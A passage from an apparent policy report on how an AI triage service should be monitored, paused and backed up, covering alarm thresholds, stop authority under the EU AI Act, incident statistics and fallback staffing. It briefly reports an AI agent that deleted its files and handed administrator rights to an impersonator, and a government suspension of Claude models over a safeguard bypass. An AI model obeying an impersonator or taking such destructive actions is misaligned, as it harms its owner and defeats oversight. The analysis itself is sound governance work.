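A trial also pools all its data, because the treatment stays the same throughout. If a service did this, its earlier good results would hide a new fault. After 300 normal days and ten days of the faulty update, the invented service's overall miss rate would be 5.1%, which is within the range of chance. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this problem because its total cannot fall below zero, so earlier good results cannot offset a later rise in misses.

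### Watch, restrict, pause

With a single alarm level, the operator has to choose between reacting too often and reacting too late. Three levels let the operator match the severity of the response to the strength of the evidence. Each level needs a trigger, a deadline and a recipient whom the operator has named in advance, with a deputy for nights and holidays.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Action |
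|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Running total reaches 3, an early signal leaves its normal range, or one credible report of a missed emergency arrives | Finish the checks within 24 hours | Clinical safety officer on duty | Hold all updates, read recent cases and run the standard test of emergency cases |
| Restrict | Running total reaches 5, the standard test fails, or the watch checks are late | In force within 4 hours | Operator's medical director | Withdraw the latest update if the earlier version has passed its tests; otherwise have nurses check the riskiest advice |
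| Pause | Running total reaches 8 and the restricted system has not passed the standard test, or the restriction is late or cannot contain a dangerous fault | Decision within 1 hour | The person authorised to pause, with a copy to the regulator | Stop new conversations and move patients to the fallback |

In the invented service, chance alone would trigger a watch about every two weeks and a restriction about every four months, and would push the total to 8 about once in seven years. After the faulty update, the total would reach the three levels about two, three and five days after the first results arrived. This spacing suits the consequences, since a watch takes a few people a day's work, while a pause can itself harm patients.

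Harm can also continue while a deadline runs. At 60 additional missed emergencies a day, the faulty update would cause 10 during the four hours allowed for a restriction and 60 during a 24-hour watch. If a message goes unanswered, the case should therefore move to the next step automatically. Losing the hospital data starts a watch, and failing to restore them within 24 hours leads to a restriction.

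Because results take seven days to arrive, those received in the week after a restriction describe patients who used the system before it. The total would keep rising to 8 even if the restriction had fixed the fault, so the pause trigger also depends on the standard test, which gives a result the same day. Meanwhile, staff should start a second running total for contacts since the restriction.

### Fixed triggers and judgement

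Triggers set in advance protect a decision from pressure at the time. Suppose the invented service's total reaches 5 in January, when emergency departments are full and managers dread sending them more patients. Someone will suggest that this month's patients are sicker, or that a new reviewer is too strict. The explanation may be right, but the staff at La Porte also had a familiar explanation for their alarm, and pilots continue most unstable approaches against the rules. If winter makes triage harder, the operator should account for that in the chart in the autumn.

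The case for judgement is that nobody can list every fault in advance. Suppose an update makes the invented service miss every case of a rare emergency that affects two callers a day. The national miss rate would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which the chart would almost certainly not detect, but a hospital doctor who saw two such patients in a week might notice the problem. The monitoring studies also report faults that no preset limit on missed cases would have explained. At the hospitals using DERM, a routine audit found that staff had taken some pictures with an unapproved lens. El Arab and colleagues describe a radiology tool whose false alarms varied with the make of the scanner.

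The case for using judgement is also stronger when the number itself is doubtful. Clinical reviewers disagree about what counts as an emergency, so a change of reviewers could push the total over a threshold even if the system hasn't changed. Trial boards treat their boundaries as strong guidance for this reason. They may recommend stopping before the results cross a boundary, or continuing afterwards if other evidence supports it. But unlike a trial board, the managers of a triage service have a stake in keeping it running, and they often have only hours to decide, whereas a board can deliberate for a few days.

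Numerical thresholds and staff judgment can work together if staff can add restrictions more easily than they can cancel them. Any clinician, auditor or member of staff should be able to start a watch on suspicion alone, and the medical director should be able to restrict the system before a threshold is reached. Cancelling a step that a threshold has triggered should require written reasons, the agreement of someone outside the team that runs the system, and an expiry time, such as 24 hours, after which the step takes effect unless those who cancelled it renew their decision. This arrangement errs towards caution, so some restrictions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

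Thresholds that cause too many false alarms are also harmful, because staff become slow to believe the next alarm. The operator should review the thresholds every year against the number of alarms and what each one turned out to be. It should not change the thresholds while an alarm is open, and the auditor should see the reasons for any change that makes the system harder to stop.

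## Deciding who may stop the system

A trigger leads to a pause only if somebody has the right to order one and the means to carry it out. In a national triage service, the operator, the developer, the supplier of the underlying model and the regulator could all claim that right, and the nurses who take over difficult cases may be the first to see a fault. If these parties haven't agreed in advance who decides, they will have to argue about it while the faulty update in the hypothetical service causes an additional missed emergency every 24 minutes.

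### Four questions about any stop

Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system. What can people technically halt, and what harm might the halt do? Who may order it, and over whose objection? What evidence justifies it? Whose knowledge counts when someone proposes, confirms or disputes a stop? The answers are easy for an escalator, because anyone can see a trapped rider and press the red button, which is usually safe, but for a triage service they depend on who is asking. The table gives a suggested allocation for the invented service.

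| | Can halt | Should be allowed to order | On what evidence | Knows best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | A conversation, by taking it over | A takeover, a watch, or a one-hour halt in the nurse's own area | Suspicion, with a written reason | What patients say after the app has misjudged them |
| Clinical safety officer | Updates that are not yet live | A watch and a hold on all updates | A credible report or an early signal | Patterns across many reports |
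| Operator's senior clinicians | New conversations, in one area or nationally | A restriction or a pause | A threshold, or their own written judgement | Staffing, telephone capacity and patient outcomes |
| Developer | Its own software, for every customer | Withdrawal of an update; a full halt only after warning the operator, unless waiting is more dangerous | A failed test or a security breach | What changed in the latest release |
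| Model supplier | The model, for every customer | Withdrawal of the model, with notice | A serious fault in the model, or a legal order | Faults that other customers have reported |
| Regulator | Usually nothing directly | Suspension of a version at every site | Audit findings, reports from several sites or a missed deadline | Whether other operators have the same fault |

The operator should hold the power to pause the whole service, because only the operator knows whether enough nurses are on shift to take the calls. The developer could switch the system off in seconds and leave about 2,000 people an hour without an answer. The operator should give the decision to a senior clinician on a duty rota who does not manage the triage service or its budget. If neither that clinician nor a deputy responds within the hour allowed, the authority should pass to the medical director. Managers and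 suppliers should have the right to object to a pause order, but not to delay it.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the surrounding program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places, and stopping the agent at one can leave activity running at another. If the supplier stopped the model in a triage service, appointments already booked on its advice would stand. The most useful switch for triage is at the app's entrance, where the operator can send new conversations to a nurse instead of the AI system. The operator should control this switch directly, without having to phone the developer.

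The switch also needs a reliable check on who is using it. In one case Perez describes, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Without a reliable check, someone impersonating the duty clinician could shut down national triage with one message.

### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's finding that nothing stopped about 80% of harmful AI systems comes from the AI Incident Database, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his method and excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system. He did not count withdrawing a system after the harm was complete as a stop. The 972 therefore include a 2016 case in which a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed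 its patrol, even though the mall took its robots out of use within days.

The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or other executive body | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

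Built-in cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, account for only 13% of the stops. A person or institution decided to make the rest.

Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one, and found none in which it was impossible in principle. In 340, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In 506, the legal or institutional authority to stop it was missing, and in the remaining 126, the technology was missing. His main example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges did not halt it, and nobody else was responsible for doing so.

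The pattern reversed where the harm was physical, with technology missing in 51 of 64 cases and authority in 13. Of those 51 cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, and most of the 18 concerned self-harm or medical advice. Presumably the software had no way to recognise the danger during the conversation. Technology was also missing in 30 of 35 cases involving agentic systems, which act over several steps with little supervision. Triage shares features of both groups, because it gives information but its errors injure people. A triage operator therefore has to name someone with authority to stop the system and build a way to detect the fault.

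#### How far to trust the figures

Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents. Perez settled their disagreements using a procedure he had fixed beforehand, which included deciding some cases himself. The table shows how often the models agreed before he did this. Cohen's kappa adjusts the agreement rate for chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

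| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What, if anything, stopped the system? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Could something have stopped it? | 60% | 0.32 |

Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. More worryingly, two models can evidently make the same mistake. Perez chose 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, reviewed them himself, and changed five.

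The figure of 506 is less secure than the 972. Perez has no agreement rate for whether the missing element was legal or technical. Under his coding rules, harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, also automatically counted as cases of missing authority, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506. Without those 331 cases, authority would be missing in 175 and technology in 126, so missing authority would still account for a majority, but 58% instead of 80%.

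The models' answers also often differed about operators that could have switched off their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. One reader might say that a stop was available but not used, and another that no one had the authority to require it. A health authority is usually in this position, since it is entitled to switch off its triage app but no rule specifies when it must.

Quiet, successful stops rarely make the news, so the database probably understates how often operators stop faulty AI.

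### Stop duties and powers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for stopping a high-risk system among its developer, its operator and the national market surveillance authority that enforces the Act.

| Provision | Who acts | When | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | Developer | Before sale | Build in a stop button or similar procedure that the operator's staff can use to reach a safe state |
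| Article 20 | Developer | It has reason to think the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| Article 26(5) | Operator | It has reason to think that use as instructed may present a risk | Suspend its own use, and inform the developer or distributor and the authority |
| Article 79 | Authority | It finds that the system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall, and impose measures itself if the company fails to act |

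The operator's duty is the most direct of these. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an operator with reason to suspect such a risk "shall suspend the use of that system". The health authority still has to work out who decides to suspend it, on what evidence, and who may approve a restart. The quoted paragraph does not mention the risk of the fallback, which could be worse than a restricted version of the system. The suspension covers only the operator's own use, so a neighbouring region could keep running the same faulty release.

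Perez identifies another weakness in the evidence. The operator has to judge the system against instructions that the developer wrote, and the Act gives the operator no independent way to find faults. After a serious incident, the operator must inform the developer first and then the authority. He proposes informing both at once, giving operators access to the developer's test records, and setting a deadline for the authority to respond to credible evidence from an operator. All three would help in triage. Serious incidents currently must be reported to the authority within 15 days, or ten if someone has died. In ten days, the hypothetical faulty update would cause 600 additional missed emergencies.

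A health authority can also become the legal developer by accident. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts its own name on a high-risk system generally takes over the developer's duties. The company that built the system must then cooperate and provide reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that the Act ties this help to conformity assessment and does not mention stopping the system. A national health service that wants to put its own brand on the triage app should first secure a contractual right to halt the software and roll it back.

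#### Whether a public authority can halt a running system

Perez writes that the Act gives private parties the power to stop a running system and that no public authority may invoke it. This is correct about the stop button in Article 14 but too broad as a statement about public powers in general.

Under Article 79(2) of the EU AI Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period the authority may set, of up to 15 working days. If the company does not act adequately, paragraph 5 (quoted in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*) requires the authority to take provisional measures itself, which can include prohibiting or restricting the system's supply, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. The Act's definition of recall includes "disabling the use" of a system that operators already have, so a public authority can order a triage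 system already in use to be disabled, as Perez acknowledges in his footnotes.

This power is slow to use, however, because the authority must first evaluate the system and give the company a chance to correct it. If the company had fifteen working days, the faulty update would cause 1,260 additional missed emergencies over those three weeks, although the authority could set a much shorter period. The evaluation could also start sooner if the authority already had good access. The European Commission says these authorities can monitor systems remotely and obtain data sets and source code.

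Two other features suit triage well. The European Commission's *Article 82* also lets the authority require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. This matters because a faulty update could pass every required procedure. The European Commission's *Article 79* requires the authority to inform the Commission and the other member states if a breach extends beyond one country.

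Patients have much less influence. The European Commission expects individual complaints to make an "essential contribution" to enforcement, but Perez notes that an authority only has to take a complaint into account. A triage service can give patients the simpler power to leave the AI conversation at any point and reach a person.

### How rare binding stop requirements are

Seven of the forty instruments in Perez's survey have binding stop requirements: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on AI, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts target systems in operation. California's act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated.

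The Vietnamese law divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers must act to correct, suspend or recall the system, and the competent agency can order a suspension when necessary. The Korean act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The test is simple, but so many agencies can apply it that a triage operator might not know whose instructions to expect.

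The figure of seven in forty depends on how one counts instruments. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez lists in a single row of his table. Counting them as one instrument makes the figure seven in twenty-eight. He also left out laws that regulate older activities in which AI is now used, which presumably excludes medical device law. A triage product that qualifies as a medical device may therefore be subject to stop powers that the survey does not include.

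### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The businesses and public bodies that used Anthropic's two restricted models had no say in the US government's June 2026 order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June applied even to foreign nationals living in the US and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order took effect immediately, and according to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check every user, so it switched both models off for everyone.

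According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks. The firm called this the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Perez says the directive remains unpublished. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

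Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government authorised a limited return of Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass. In a 30 June letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence. Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. An outsider could test whether the filter blocked the bypass, but could hardly test whether the model was aligned with US interests.

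The government can also restrict a model without issuing an order. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied under protest.

No prudent operator would have moved a triage service to Fable 5 when it was three days old, but a similar order could apply to an older model. If the invented service had depended on Fable 5, it would have had 90 minutes to prepare, during which about 3,100 people would have contacted it. It would then have needed another way to handle 950,000 contacts over 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the developer might have switched to one of them, but the auditor would not have tested the service with that model. A government that orders a model's withdrawal should give essential services time to hand over their users, unless the model is more dangerous to those users than an abrupt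 stop.

### What the developers' own pauses show

Developers sometimes stop voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its critical level of cybersecurity capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls but continued developing the model. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had undone some of a model's training in February and frozen some training environments in April. Perez notes that Anthropic had announced neither step at the time.

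In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a White House accord that recommends controls and audits but, according to Perez, does not mention halting a system.

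The August disclosures show that companies will sometimes accept a delay at their own expense. But each company decided what to pause, for how long and when to tell anyone, and none of these pauses withdrew a model that customers were using. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't provide for halting a model already in use. A health service therefore can't count on its supplier to stop in time. Voluntary stops still matter, since private decisions were the most common kind of stop in the incident study. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. A triage contract should require the developer to tell the operator on the same day about any pause that affects the product, and should not penalise the developer for a justified pause.

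### How many people should have the power

The main reason to let many people stop a system is that the person who notices the danger may be junior and far from the control room. For example, a London railway's 1898 rules required drivers, guards and gatekeepers on duty to carry small explosive charges to place on the track, and any driver who heard one explode had to stop.

People who have the power to stop a system do not always use it. In February 2026 an escalator at a station near Boston trapped Steven McCluskey by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that nurses need regular reminders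 that they are allowed to intervene.

When many people can stop a system, some will stop it wrongly. One British train company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. In triage, honest mistakes would probably be more common than malice. If the hypothetical service had 1,000 nurses and each wrongly stopped it for an hour once in ten years, there would be 100 wrongful stops a year. National stops would needlessly move about 208,000 contacts a year to the fallback, compared with about 2,080 if each stop covered only the nurse's own area, with 1% of the traffic.

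Junior staff should be able to stop the system quickly, but only locally and for a short time. For example, a nurse could halt it in their own area for one hour, which would protect patients there and alert the clinical safety officer, who would start monitoring the system. If nurses in two areas halt the system on the same day, the medical director should have to decide whether to restrict it nationally. This would bring a fault that affects everyone to a senior person's attention quickly, without letting one nurse's mistake close the service.

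A regulator's order can also be wrong, and it reaches much further. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to stop a triage system should therefore specify the version and use it covers.

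Perez recommends that emergency orders against the companies supplying AI infrastructure give reasons, expire unless the authority renews them, set conditions for restart and allow prompt review. The same terms would suit a regulator's order against a triage service. The order should stay in force during the review, since a company could otherwise keep a dangerous system running by appealing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get a decision within five days, with the order in force meanwhile. But the bill sets no expiry date or restart conditions, and would allow an order only after an incident had occurred.

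### Protecting people who stop it

A nurse may face an angry manager for halting the system in error, or be blamed for a missed emergency after failing to halt it. Legal scholars call someone in this position a "liability sponge" because the person absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. Giving nurses a stop button without protecting them could make their position worse.

Existing law mainly protects people who report a danger. California and Connecticut forbid developers of frontier AI to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. None of these laws clearly protects a nurse at a health authority who halts a system that may comply with every rule. American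 workers may also refuse work they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, but a nurse at a desk would struggle to use that right to protect a patient at home.

The operator should fill this gap in its employment policy. A stop would be in good faith if the person honestly believed that patients were at risk, stayed within their powers, recorded a reason and told the duty officer at once. Anyone who met these conditions would face no discipline or claim for costs, even if the system turned out to be working properly. Malicious stops would remain misconduct. London's railway byelaws similarly penalise only those who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Someone outside the triage service's management should decide disputed cases, because its managers are responsible for meeting the targets that a stop disrupts.

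If the operator owes the developer a fee for every contact lost during a pause, senior clinicians will feel pressure to keep the system running. The operator's contract with the developer should waive such fees for stops made in good faith. No confidentiality clause should prevent staff from talking to the regulator or the auditor.

The auditor can check whether protection from retaliation works by asking the people who stopped the system in the past year what happened to them afterwards. If 1,000 nurses had the power to stop the system and none used it in that time, the auditor should ask whether they were afraid to.

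## Keeping a fallback that can carry the load

The clinician who orders a pause also has to decide what patients will use instead. A full halt is only one option, and in the hypothetical triage service, which has 400 nurses available, it would lead to more missed emergencies than leaving the faulty update running.

### Five ways to fall back

The table lists the options from the least drastic to the most.

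| Option | Right when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous version | The trouble began with a release, and the old version has passed tests in today's system | Both versions use the same faulty model or data |
| Restrict the AI system to low-risk cases | Fixed questions can separate the dangerous cases | The AI system does the sorting, or the fault affects every kind of case |
| Have staff confirm its advice | Nobody knows the cause yet | Staff see the same wrong data, or approve by habit |
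| Switch to fixed rules | The model is faulty or unavailable | The rules read the same faulty data or run on the same failed servers |
| Halt entirely | Nobody can trust the system with any case, or it has already gone | Too few people can answer |

Returning to the previous version is the natural choice after a bad release because patients notice nothing and the operator needs no extra staff, but it undoes only what the release changed. Suppose releases 30 and 31 of the invented app both use the same supplier's model, and the supplier has altered it. Going back to release 30 restores the old instructions and filters but leaves the altered model in place.

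A broken data feed causes the same problem. If patients' medication lists arrive empty, both releases may rate a man who has hit his head as low-risk, because the list doesn't show that he takes blood thinners. A nurse who relies on the same empty list could make the same mistake. The remedy is to disconnect the lists and ask patients what they take.

Under a restriction, nurses take the contacts most likely to be emergencies and the AI system keeps the rest. A rule simpler than the AI system has to sort the contacts, for example by the patient's age and the main symptom they pick from a list. If the AI system did the sorting and underrated chest pain, it would also put patients with chest pain in the low-risk group.

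Confirmation is useful while staff are still looking for the cause. A nurse reads each conversation in which the app is about to tell a patient that they don't need emergency care, and can overrule it. The check is limited because nurses can't see what the app failed to ask, and because people tend to agree with software, as the mammography study of experienced radiologists suggests. Hiding the app's advice until the nurse has reached a view should help, though it takes longer.

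Software with fixed rules presents set questions and sends anyone with a warning sign to hospital. It doesn't need the model, so it can keep working if the supplier withdraws it, but it leads to more over-triage.

A full halt makes sense if, for example, an intruder has altered the system's advice. Even then, the operator should shut the service down in sequence.

### What 400 nurses can carry

In the invented service, a nurse spends 12 minutes on each contact and so handles 37.5 in a shift of seven and a half hours. Nurses miss 4% of emergencies, slightly fewer than the AI system's normal 5%. The operator has 400 nurse shifts a day for the fallback. After a full halt:

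- The nurses answer 400 × 37.5 = 15,000 contacts, or 30% of the total.
- Those contacts include 600 emergencies, and the nurses miss 24 of them.
- The other 1,400 emergencies are among people who cannot get through. Most of them find help elsewhere, but 30%, or 420, go without timely care.

The total is 444 missed emergencies a day, counting people who go without timely care. The faulty AI system misses 160 and the previous version 100. If the fallback covers a share *c* of contacts, the daily number is:

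2,000 × [0.04*c* + 0.30(1 − *c*)]

This falls to 160 when *c* is about 85%, which takes about 1,130 nurse shifts. With fewer shifts, a full halt does more harm than the fault. The operator would need about 1,280 shifts to do better than the previous version.

The least certain input is the assumption that 30% of emergencies go without timely care. If the true figure were 15%, a full halt would do better than the faulty AI system at about 850 shifts. An operator could estimate this share by tracing what happened to callers who gave up during earlier telephone failures. Patients who call repeatedly would raise the requirement.

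The formula also assumes that nurses answer people in order of arrival. The important measure is the share of emergencies they reach, and asking a few fixed questions at the start could raise it. The table compares the options, assuming that the questions pick out the riskiest 30% of contacts and that these include 70% of the emergencies.

| Response (invented service, up to 400 nurse shifts) | Missed emergencies a day |
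|---|---|
| Full halt, nurses answer in order of arrival | 444 |
| Full halt, nurses answer the riskiest 30% | 236 |
| Faulty AI system continues unchecked | 160 |
| Fixed rules for everyone | 120 |
| Faulty AI system restricted, nurses take the riskiest 30% | 104 |
| Return to the previous version | 100 |
| Faulty AI system continues, nurses read all its non-emergency advice | 80 |

The last row assumes that nurses catch half of the emergencies the system has missed. At three minutes per conversation, 320 shifts would be enough to read every conversation. If nurses caught only a quarter, 120 missed emergencies would remain, so the operator needs to measure how many they catch before relying on this option. If the previous version is available, nurses could read its advice too, which would leave 50 missed emergencies.

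The fixed rules in the table miss 6% of emergencies and send 20% of all contacts to hospital. About 8,100 of the people sent each day would not need to go, or 81 at each of a hundred emergency departments. Having nurses reassess everyone first would reduce the load on hospitals, but the nurses would wrongly send home 4% of the real emergencies among them. Missed emergencies would then rise from 120 to 195 a day, which is worse than with the faulty AI system.

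A regulator could use sums like these to set a minimum that every operator must be able to deliver without AI. Perez proposes a legal duty of this kind for hospitals, banks and utilities. They would have to restore a defined minimum, such as enough capacity to triage patients, but not normal service. He finds no such duty in existing continuity law or in AI legislation. The EU AI Act states only that developers "may" achieve robustness through backup plans. The AI Kill Switch Act would have a US cabinet secretary consider requiring a way to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

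For triage, the minimum should be set as a share of emergencies reached, because an operator could meet a target for calls answered by handling the easy calls quickly.

### When hospitals lost their computers

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows computers at once, crashing those that installed it. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals by repeatedly checking from outside whether their internet services responded. It had data on 2,232 hospitals that use Epic's record software, and 759 of them (34%) had disruptions.

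Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care, including access to patient records and scans, and fetal monitoring. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling. Most outages ended within six hours, but 7.8% lasted more than 48. A fix was available, but someone had to install it on each computer by hand.

Tully and colleagues counted failed connections, not injured patients, and some hospitals may have had workarounds not visible from outside. Still, the outage shows how a fallback can fail along with the system it is meant to replace. Emergency services in several countries also had trouble that day. A triage operator whose nurses use the same security software as its AI system could lose both at once. The operator should keep its list of reserve staff on paper, because the scheduling software may be down.

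There is better evidence of harm from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its own systems until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It compared these hospitals with others that were attacked at least five weeks later, which is a sensible control group because both sets were vulnerable to attack.

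Hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose by 34–38%. If 3 in 100 such patients normally died, about 4 would die during an attack.

Pausing one triage system should do less harm per patient than that, because the hospitals would still have their records and laboratories. But a caller who can't get through has no medical help, whereas the patients in the study had staff at the bedside.

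The attack on Synnovis is closer to a triage pause, because hospitals lost one supplier's service and kept the rest. Synnovis runs laboratories for hospitals and GPs in south-east London, and ransomware disabled its systems on 3 June 2024. According to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, and were still postponing a few in the sixteenth week.

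Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) reported at least two cases of severe harm, 11 of moderate harm and more than 120 of low harm by January 2025. The Independent later reported that 170 patients had been harmed in total. One patient died unexpectedly at King's College Hospital. According to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*, the hospital trust named a long wait for a blood test result as one of several contributing factors.

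A fallback may also have to last longer than planners expect. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage, reports an average downtime of more than 24 days after a successful attack on a hospital. Nurses could cover a weekend by working overtime, but they could hardly do so for 24 days, so the plan needs a second group of staff and a date by which they start.

### Whether staff keep their skills

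The capacity calculation assumes that nurses still miss only 4% of emergencies after months or years of leaving most triage to the AI system. The best-known evidence against that assumption comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors then used it in some examinations but not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each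 of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and the earlier and later patients differed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas. That difference would have hidden a decline, though others could have produced one. Zhou also points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which affects how much they find, or make clear how patients came to be in the later group. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

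Budzyń and colleagues describe their colonoscopy study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it, printed with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

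A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It found no lasting drop in the share of examinations that detected a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
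| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the software. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss of skill. The inexperienced group was also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden such a loss. The same problem affects a three-year Japanese study that an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls reassuring.

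Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. A triage pause is more like the Polish case, because nurses would have to work without the software on the first day, straight after relying on it.

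None of these studies tested triage nurses, but even a small loss would matter. If the nurses in the invented service missed 6% of emergencies instead of 4%, a full halt would need about 1,220 shifts to beat the faulty AI system, up from 1,130. If they missed 8%, no number of nurses would be enough.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend working regularly with the AI switched off and measuring performance separately with and without it. A triage service could do both by having each nurse spend one shift in five handling ordinary contacts without the AI. With 400 nurses on duty, that would be 80 shifts and 3,000 contacts a day, or 6% of all contacts.

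The separate measurement also guards against a misleading comparison. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it had already lost some skill. An operator that compares its AI system with nurses who are out of practice could likewise conclude that it no longer needs the nurses.

### Depending on one supplier

An airline doesn't build its aircraft, but it has its own flight data and engineers who understand the aircraft. Perez argues that organisations using AI depend more completely on their supplier because they cannot inspect the model. The EU AI Act requires a developer and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access for compliance, but not on access for stopping the system.

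The *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry coalition, tells health organisations to plan for model rollback, recovery and the end of a product's life. It also criticises one-sided contracts that shift risk to the buyer. The guide rates AI-driven triage as "High" impact, the second-highest of its four levels, and reserves the top level, "Critical", for near-autonomous decisions that affect patients' lives. A national app that advises patients with no clinician in between seems to fit the top level.

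The auditor already needs the contract to keep the old model version available. For the fallback, the contract for the invented service should add at least these points:

- The developer gives six months' notice before retiring the previous release or the model behind it.
- The operator receives an hourly copy of open referrals and promised calls, in a form nurses can read without the developer's software.
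- The operator may send any share of contacts to another supplier at any time.
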